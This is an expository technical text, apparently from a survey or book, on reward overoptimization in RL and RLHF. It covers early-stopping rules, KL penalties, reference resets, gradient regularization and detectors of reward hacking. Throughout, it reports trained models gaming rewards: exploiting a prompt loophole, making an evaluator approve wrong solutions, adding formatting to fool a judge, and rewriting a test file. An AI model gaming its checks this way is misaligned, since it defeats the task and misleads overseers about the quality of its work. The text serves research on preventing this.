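Early stopping leaves the proxy reward unchanged and tries to end training near the peak of the true reward. Designers usually can't observe that peak, so they need another way to tell when it is near. Karwowski and colleagues gave a geometric explanation of why the true reward rises before it falls, and used it to derive a stopping rule with a guarantee.

### Straight lines and turns

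Their explanation treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, as the proof about hackable proxies did. With a finite number of states and actions, the achievable points fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Each corner is a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. A reward is a direction in this space, and the return under that reward grows at a constant rate along it.

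Suppose an agent starts from a random policy inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. At first it moves in a straight line along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return also rises along this line. Eventually the path meets a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action has reached zero. The path then turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. The true return can fall only after a turn, when the new direction may lead away from the true reward.

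In an example with invented numbers, an agent meets situations A and B equally often and chooses between two actions in each. The second action always earns 0. The first action earns 4 in A under both rewards, but in B it earns 3 under the proxy and −3 under the true reward. The angle between the two rewards is 74 degrees.

| Point on the path | Chance of first action in A | Chance of first action in B | Proxy return | True return |
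|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Turn | 100% | 87.5% | 3.31 | 0.69 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 3.50 | 0.50 |

Stopping at the turn keeps the true return at 0.69. Early stopping can only yield a policy that training passes through, and here training never comes near the best policy, which takes the first action in A and the second in B and would earn 2.00.

After the turn, each unit of movement raises the proxy return only 60 percent as much as before. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rate never increases from one segment of the path to the next. Later segments therefore point further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in true return more likely as optimization continues.

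The paper's own example has two states and two actions, so its four deterministic policies are the corners of a quadrilateral. The paper compares two proxies, one exactly halfway between the true reward and the other proxy. (The text reverses which proxy is nearer to the true reward, but the reward tables show the correct order.) When training on the farther proxy reached the edge of the quadrilateral, it turned toward a different corner from the one that is best for the true reward, and the true return rose and then fell.

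### How common the drop is

To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated gridworlds with up to 196 cells (some with a cliff to avoid), tree-shaped environments, and environments with random transitions. In each environment they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then increased the optimization pressure, either by weakening a bonus for random behavior or by making the agent choose high-value actions more consistently.

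The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the resulting 30,400 data points. Drops tended to be larger when the proxy was farther from the true reward, while the number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3 percent figure includes drops of any size, and most were small. It also depends on how the researchers mixed the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies written by people fail.

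A bonus for random behavior is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, so part of the experiment shows the effect of weakening a penalty rather than of training for longer. The two are related, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping.

### The stopping rule

Suppose designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

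change in proxy return / distance moved in occupancy < sin(θ) × size of the proxy

The proxy's size equals the gain per unit of movement in its own direction, which is the rate of gain on the first straight segment.

To see why this works, let α be the angle between a step and the proxy's direction. The proxy gain per unit of movement is then cos(α) times the size of the proxy. The true reward may lie up to θ away from the proxy on the side opposite the step, so its angle with the step can be as large as α + θ. If that angle exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos(α) < sin(θ), the step lowers the return under that reward.

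If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold sin(θ) is 0.5. A segment on which the proxy return rises at 0.8 of its initial rate is safe, because α is 37 degrees and the largest possible angle to the true reward is 67 degrees. At 0.4 of the initial rate, α is 66 degrees and the largest possible angle is 96 degrees, so the segment is not safe. In the example with situations A and B, θ is 74 degrees and the threshold is 0.96, so the rule stops optimization at the turn. If the first action in B instead had a true reward of 1, θ would be 23 degrees and the threshold 0.39. Optimization would then continue to the end, and the true return would rise from 2.44 at the turn to 2.50.

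The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so following it would stop training at the start, when the proxy return is rising fastest. The rule is correct in the theorem and its corollary.

The rule is optimal in that it stops at the last point before some reward within θ of the proxy starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues state that it also picks the policy with the highest worst-case return on the path. If return is measured as gain over the starting policy, this is true when the rule stops at the first turn, and the policy then also has the highest worst-case gain in the whole polytope. But if the rule has already allowed one turn, going slightly past its stopping point can raise the worst-case gain, because the reward that starts to fall there may not be the one that has gained least.

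### What the guarantee costs

In tests on the same environments, the rule prevented every drop, though 320 data points are missing because of numerical errors. But stopping early also lost a lot of true reward, as the table shows. The ranges in the table cover the two ways of increasing optimization pressure.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
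| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Gridworld | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Gridworld with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Gridworld with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The losses occur because the rule stops as soon as any reward within θ would fall, even though most of them would keep rising. Stopping lost nearly all the true reward in the worst tests and saved up to 62 percent in others. For cases where full optimization caused a drop, a line Karwowski and colleagues fitted to their results implies that stopping breaks even, on average, when the drop is about 21 percent of the range between the worst and best true returns. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop matters more than performance.

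### What designers would need to know

The rule requires an upper limit on θ. If the limit is too high, training stops earlier than necessary. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true return can fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward or, when the reward is learned, from the amount of data used to learn it.

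A reader of Karwowski and colleagues' summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objected that assuming any useful limit on θ ignores the main problem. The reader argued that in typical failures, the proxy isn't even approximately right outside familiar conditions, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes.

The simplified tomato garden supports this objection. Its proxy correlates well with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, but the angle gives the rarely visited sprinkler as much weight as any other condition. If the robot can divide its time among the three conditions in any way, the angle is 109 degrees and even the first straight segment lowers the true return, so no stopping point after the start would be safe. A designer who estimated θ from the reference policy's usual behavior would miss this.

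The rule also requires knowing how far the policy has moved in occupancy. This distance can be calculated exactly in a small environment, but in a large one designers would have to estimate it from sample runs, which takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. For a language model, the occupancy of each long answer is far too small to measure by counting. Another reader doubted that training language models resembles steepest ascent through a polytope. If training takes a different path, the rule may stop at a worse point than necessary, but it still prevents a drop in true reward if θ is correct and the measurements are accurate.

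### Signals in ordinary training

Developers therefore usually decide when to stop using more direct evidence. Lambert describes the sign of overoptimization as a reward-model score that keeps rising while held-out evaluations or human judgments get worse. Collecting human judgments regularly is slow and expensive, so developers often use a test set with known answers or a stronger reward model instead. A stronger model helps only if its errors differ from the proxy's. If it was trained on the same preference data as the proxy, like the main evaluation model in Eisenstein's experiments, it can miss some of the hacking and show the peak in quality too late.

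Evaluation scores are also noisy. If two checkpoints each answer a separate set of 500 questions with accuracy near 50 percent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a single drop of 3 points is weak evidence that the peak has passed.

*EvalStop* (2026) automates early stopping for computing platforms that train many models at once. In simulation, 98 percent of its alarms were correct, and it raised false alarms on 1.5 percent of healthy runs. Stopping at a fixed point in training or when the loss leveled off either caused far more false alarms or caught about half as many overoptimized runs. If the 98 and 1.5 percent figures count whole runs, at least 42 percent of the simulated runs must have been overoptimizing. On a platform where only 5 percent of runs were overoptimizing, at most 78 percent of alarms would be correct at the same false-alarm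 rate. *EvalStop* has not yet used data from real training.

A KL threshold is easier to monitor because it doesn't require evaluating the answers. The threshold can be approximate because the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning is fairly flat near its peak. On that curve, stopping at half the peak's KL keeps 95 percent of the maximum gain in true reward, and stopping at twice the peak's KL keeps 92 percent. Stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL keeps 85 percent, but stopping at four times keeps only 61 percent, so stopping too early loses less reward than stopping too late. The threshold has to come from earlier runs with the same training method.

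Developers can also stop training when they detect reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers more often than those of a model trained with the same kind of reward model and a KL penalty. According to the paper, early stopping did better because it leaves the policy unrestricted until the detector finds reward hacking, whereas the penalty restricts the policy throughout training.

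### When exploits appear suddenly

The flat peak in Gao's curve applies to gradual overoptimization. An exploit that spreads within a few dozen steps leaves much less time to react. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The proxy reward leveled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

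Researchers looked for a sign of reward exploitation in the model's parameters. Between steps 20 and 80 of a clean run, the main direction of the parameter changes stayed much the same, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means no change in direction. In the run that learned the exploit, similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. This comparison doesn't show that the drop gives early warning, because the proxy reward had already leveled off by step 80.

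Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the timing of exploits more precisely. A language model scored answers against a written list of criteria, and the researchers added a bonus for a chosen flaw, such as self-praise. The score without the bonus served as the true reward. They dated the start of hacking to the step where the scores with and without the bonus had clearly diverged and the flaw had become common among high-scoring answers.

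Six of the eight combinations of task and flaw led to hacking, which started anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six, use of the flaw rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps. The exception was a rigid answer format that was hard for the model to produce even when asked. Evaluating every 100 steps could therefore miss most of the transition, and a stopping time that works for one exploit may be far too late for another.

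Hacking started sooner when the flaw tended to appear in good answers early in training. It began at step 68 for phrases of blessing in medical answers, which were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. It began at steps 460 and 478 for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. The earliest exploits may therefore be hard to recognize, because at first they spread along with real improvement.

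The researchers also tested whether language models could find where the exploit began from the prompts, answers and visible scores alone. The best agent was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed three of the six cases. The agent compared early and late parts of the training log, so it needed data from after the exploit had spread. Developers therefore can't use such a detector to stop training before that happens, but they can use it to choose which saved copy of the model to return to.

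Saving copies of the model during training makes late detection of an exploit much less damaging, because developers can return to an earlier copy and lose only the computation spent since then. Returning to it doesn't undo harm that an agent has already caused in a real environment during training. The earlier model may also have begun to use the exploit, in which case further training could quickly bring the behavior back.

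Forecasts could help developers choose a stopping time before training starts. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that gives a range of times at which exploits may take over. Developers could plan to stop at the 20th percentile of that range, which the simulator predicted slightly better than five real runs did. But half of the model's answers are already exploits at takeover, so a safe stopping time would have to be earlier. Deng and colleagues also tested different problem orders, and exploits took over sooner when easy problems came first than in many of the alternatives. One possible reason is that this order leaves the hardest problems until late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete little with the exploit.

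### Repairing the reward and continuing

Stopping training early does not fix the flaw in the proxy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator answered questions about a model's solutions, and those answers determined the model's reward. Late in training, the model learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Stopping when validation accuracy began to fall would have avoided the collapse, but the evaluator would have remained easy to fool. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse and allowed training to continue.

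Karwowski and colleagues describe a similar approach. When their rule stops training, designers collect more information about the true reward, improve the proxy, lower θ and resume training. They prove that this process reaches the best policy for the true reward if the proxy can become arbitrarily accurate, but they have not tested it in realistic training.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the reward model between rounds of RLHF reduced overoptimization, but that the gains began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for the policy to improve.

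*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the reward during training instead of stopping early. Periodically, a language model reads the policy's recent answers and writes penalties for bad behaviors that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every new answer. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on external benchmarks, while the penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results. The method depends on the language model detecting each new behavior, so a sudden or well-hidden exploit could still spread before a penalty exists.

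## Setting the strength of the penalty in language-model training

A KL penalty acts on every update, whereas early stopping limits how long optimization lasts. The strength of the penalty therefore affects both what a model can learn and what it can exploit. A strong penalty blocks useful new behavior, while a weak one has little effect once an exploit earns enough reward. For some tasks, no intermediate strength works well, as in the gridworlds where the exploit gained more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the desired behavior did.

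### What a coefficient allows

Suppose a checker gives 1 point to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. By the formula for relative odds, the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one are exp(1/β) times as high under the ideal policy as under the reference policy. The table shows how this affects a correct answer that the reference policy gives 1 percent of the time and an exploit that it gives once in a million answers. Each column assumes that the checker accepts no other answer to that prompt.

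| β | Odds multiplied by | Correct answer rises to | Exploit rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 99.999% |
| 0.001 | 10⁴³⁴ | 100% | 100% |

At β = 0.1, the penalty works well because the exploit is much rarer than the correct answer. At β = 0.001, which several recent projects use, the penalty for a divergence of 1,000 nats is no larger than the reward for one accepted answer. Real training stops far short of the optimum for this value of β, but for reasons other than the penalty.

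GRPO often weakens the penalty further. The original version divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 16 passes, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the gap between passing and failing grows from 1 point to 4.1. The penalty is not rescaled, so β has about a quarter of its nominal effect. This happens when a model first finds a way to pass a hard problem, whether by solving it or by exploiting the reward.

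The effect of β also depends on how the software estimates the KL. Tang and Munos trained 8-billion-parameter models and found that a larger β generally reached the same training reward at a lower KL, but one faulty estimate enforced no penalty at any β. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a technical report from the developer DeepSeek, corrects a different fault in the usual GRPO estimate, ρ − 1 − ln ρ. Suppose the model samples a token that the reference policy makes 1,000 times more likely than the model does (ρ = 1,000). With that estimate in the loss, the penalty pushes up the token's log-probability with a strength of 999β. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the answer. When the two policies are the same, this reduces the push to β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β.

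### Adjusting the coefficient or capping the divergence

Choosing a fixed β requires guessing how much proxy reward an exploit might yield. An adaptive β, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, rises when the KL divergence exceeds a target, but it may respond too slowly. If each adjustment changes β by at most 2 percent, a tenfold increase takes about 116 adjustments. In the mathematics experiment of Deng and colleagues, where the prompt contained a loophole, the proxy reward leveled off within about 50 steps. With one adjustment per step, β could have risen at most 2.7-fold by then.

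A hard budget on divergence from the reference policy, such as the 10 and 20 nats in the teacher experiment, applies no matter how much reward an exploit earns. But reasoning models write very long answers, which spread the budget across so many tokens that the policy can change only a little at each one.

Developers can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current model, which is called a reference reset. The penalty then limits how far the model moves between resets, but not over the whole run.

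### Which developers keep the penalty

DeepSeek combined a weak penalty with periodic resets of the reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning alone, with rules that checked its answers and their format. The developers set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference every 400 steps. They explain that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

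For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models rather than relying on the penalty to prevent reward hacking, because its developers had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. They did need reward models when they later trained R1 to be helpful and harmless, and there they in effect combined a weak penalty with early stopping. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

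DeepSeek-V3.2 still has a KL term in its training objective. The company varies its strength by domain and weakens or omits it where necessary.

Other developers of open-weight models have dropped the penalty. DAPO, an influential 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, removes it, as *BFS-PO* (2026) notes. *Learning When to Think* (2026) follows DAPO because staying near the starting model, though it stabilizes ordinary RLHF, limits the search for new reasoning strategies. The paper trains a model to answer easy questions quickly, which the starting model rarely does, so a penalty would work against the training.

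*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al.) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without a KL penalty, and Kimi K2 among those trained with one for stability. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for reasoning models, keeps the penalty but resets the reference policy when the reward stops improving. Its developers were concerned that the penalty would otherwise grow until it dominated the reward.

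Smaller projects are similarly split. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because its two graphics processors could not hold both a reference model and the model in training. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a penalty coefficient of 0.1 to guard against over-optimization.

Training can need a penalty to stay stable even when the policy is not exploiting the reward. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without a KL term collapsed on tasks that give a reward only at the end, with errors increasing during training. The paper's KL penalty, with β = 0.04, measures divergence from the recent policy that generated the training data, not from a fixed reference.

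### What the penalty costs

The evidence that a KL penalty slows learning is fairly consistent at larger coefficients. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of mathematical training, raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a coefficient of 0.1 clearly reduced mathematical accuracy compared with weaker penalties. It also reduced the share of problems the model solved in at least one of several attempts, except on programming tasks, where that share was the highest of any setting.

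That second paper also tested whether the penalty preserves a model's general knowledge. Mixing a small amount of earlier training data into reinforcement learning preserved more of that knowledge than the penalty did. Models trained with any of the five mixtures scored higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, than any model trained with a KL penalty. Developers who want the penalty only to prevent forgetting could therefore mix in earlier data instead.

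Some of the measured harm may come from the KL estimate rather than the limit itself. The same paper uses a version of ρ − 1 − ln ρ as its penalty. Using that estimate in both the reward and the loss corrects its gradient, and Shah and colleagues found that this improved results at β = 0.1.

### Whether checked answers are safe without it

Two separate arguments for dropping the penalty are that it slows learning and that checked answers leave the model little to exploit. A developer who drops it to save memory or encourage exploration has given no reason to think the checker is sound.

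Some work supports trusting checkers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, argue that a single reward at the end is harder to exploit than a reward for each step, because it offers fewer points of attack. *Wrong the Same Way* cites Plesner and colleagues (2026), who found that errors in up to 20 percent of a checker's verdicts left performance within one point of training with a perfect checker. But it also cites Egashira and colleagues (2026), who found that systematic errors could delay learning, halt it or cause it to collapse. An exploit is a systematic error, so tolerance of noise is weak evidence of safety. Having a checker also did not stop the models in the arithmetic game from learning to rewrite the test file.

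An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues separates the two claims. They trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems, once with a rule that checked the answer and once with a small language model as the judge. The table shows true accuracy after training.

| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
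| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty lowered accuracy or made almost no difference with the rule, but raised accuracy with the judge, where it also kept the larger model from failing almost completely. Although the judge could see the correct answer, the smaller model learned to get high scores for wrong answers by adding extra brackets and formatting tags. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β in this experiment, so a different value might have lowered accuracy less with the rule or better prevented such failures with the judge.

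The rule-based reward also had a weakness, because it gave up to 2 points for a correct answer but up to 3 for formatting. Without regularization, the smaller model optimized for format at the expense of accuracy. On harder mathematics problems, continued training without regularization raised scores on the easiest fifth of questions from 87.0 to 87.9 percent but lowered them on the hardest fifth from 15.2 to 14.3 percent. The researchers count this as reward hacking too, but it is a doubtful case under the definition of an exploit, since every rewarded answer to an easy question could still be correct.

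The distinction matters more as developers extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no simple rule can check. For general tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a language model to score answers against criteria written for each prompt. In *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, Raschka describes a related model that DeepSeek trained to write mathematical proofs. A second language model grades each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and a third checks the grader's criticisms. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trains a model with no outside feedback on its answers and describes the KL penalty as critical in that setting.

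A penalty of 0.001 would do little in any of these cases if a strong exploit existed. Deng and colleagues used that coefficient, and their model still learned the loophole. For checked answers, choosing between 0.001 and zero therefore mainly affects stability, memory and speed. Protecting against an exploit would take a much stronger penalty, but developers weakened the penalty because it hindered learning.

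### Resetting the reference

In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. The first round's ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second round starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again, so after k rounds

πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β) = π₀(y) exp( r(y) / (β/k) )

A single round with the coefficient β/k would reach the same policy. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with a reset every 400, or 26 rounds. If every round had reached its optimum, the result would have matched a single round at β = 0.00004.

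Ackermann and colleagues tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using a stronger reward model's score as the true reward. They compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, two settings that should match after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar after about five rounds, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. With tuned coefficients, resets raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model. Resets did not help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5 percent without resets, 82.0 percent with them).

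They explain this by the shape of the reward around the trained policy. Small changes to the model's parameters hardly affect its average reward in a flat region but lower it at a sharp peak. In each round, the gradient grew as the reward rose, then shrank after the reward leveled off. The reward model's error on the policy's answers fell as the gradient shrank. Each reset therefore began the next round in a region where the proxy was more accurate, and the new penalty kept the model near that region. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference has the same ideal policies but doesn't hold the model there, which may be why it worked less well.

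Flatness in the proxy reward should help because similar answers usually deserve similar rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two nearly identical answers differ by at most 1 point, but their proxy rewards differ by 3. Under the standard model of human preferences, the proxy predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring answer 95 percent of the time, although the true figure is at most 73 percent. A policy at a sharp peak in the proxy reward produces many such pairs. The proof assumes continuous actions with random variation of a fixed size, so it is only a guide for text.

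Resets can make a rare exploit common, a risk that this experiment did not test. Suppose the reference policy exploits the proxy in 0.1 percent of answers, and one round multiplies the odds of an exploit by e², or about 7.4. With a fixed reference, the ideal policy's exploit rate stays at 0.7 percent. With resets, it rises to 5 percent after the second round, 29 percent after the third and 75 percent after the fourth. Each reset also makes the exploit harder to remove, even if the designers later repair the proxy, because the penalty now discourages the model from abandoning it. The designers would need to check a model for exploits before making it the new reference, and to keep earlier copies in case they miss one.

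### Penalizing steep gradients

If resets work because of flatness, designers could aim for flatness directly. Gradient regularization subtracts from the training objective a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient. This discourages the model from climbing sharp peaks, because their sides are steep. To estimate the penalty's effect, the software computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. The method needs no reference policy and adds little time. In one set-up, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, while the second gradient lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

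Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on a dataset of general instructions, using a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained Qwen2.5 policy's answer to a standard one.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
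| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, while resets showed no consistent advantage over an ordinary penalty. In two further runs of the whole process at 1.5 billion parameters, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty both times, but resets did best when the reward model was most accurate. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments, so errors in that model's preferences would not show up in the table.

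On the grade-school problems, gradient regularization reached 56.2 and 75.7 percent accuracy with the rule, and 41.0 and 67.8 percent with the judge. It therefore avoided the loss of accuracy caused by the KL penalty and protected better against the judge's errors. The comparison may favor it somewhat, because the researchers describe trying two learning rates for gradient regularization and for training without a penalty, but not for the KL penalty.

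Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no protection against a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region. A reward model that adds a little reward for every extra sentence and a loophole that works on every prompt both lack a sharp peak. In such cases, nothing limits how far the policy can move from its starting point.

### Restricting the direction of updates

Deng and colleagues restrict which parameter changes training can make, instead of penalizing what the model writes or how steep the reward is. They first fine-tune the model briefly on clean examples and record how each weight matrix changes. They then use singular value decomposition to split each change into directions ordered by size. They keep the largest 1, 5 or 10 directions in the matrix's output, and during reinforcement learning they discard every part of the gradient outside them. For example, if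 they keep one direction and a gradient has 3 units along it and 4 units at right angles to it, only the 3 units remain. When they keep several directions, they also give more weight to those along which the matrix changed most during the clean fine-tuning.

They tested this on the mathematics problems with the loophole. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole. Sharpness-aware minimization also seeks flat regions.

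| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Both flatness-based methods slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. The restriction to trusted directions kept the true reward near its peak. That peak was as high as with the other methods, so the restriction did not simply stop the model from learning.

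It is less clear how long the protection lasts. With one trusted direction, the proxy reward stayed below the level typical of the exploit for 400 steps. With five or ten, Deng and colleagues report that the model remained free of the exploit only up to step 200. If their batch size counts answers, their settings imply about 95 steps per pass, which puts the last column of the table at about step 190, just before step 200. They describe the method as delaying reward hacking.

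The method also depends on having clean examples that point in useful directions. It can block a skill that requires changes outside the trusted directions, and it can't block an exploit that the model can learn within them. Using more directions gives the model more freedom to learn both skills and exploits. Deng and colleagues report early success with updating the trusted directions during training, which could ease the limit on new skills. But if the new directions came from a model that had begun to use the loophole, they would include the exploit, just as the reference can after a reset.
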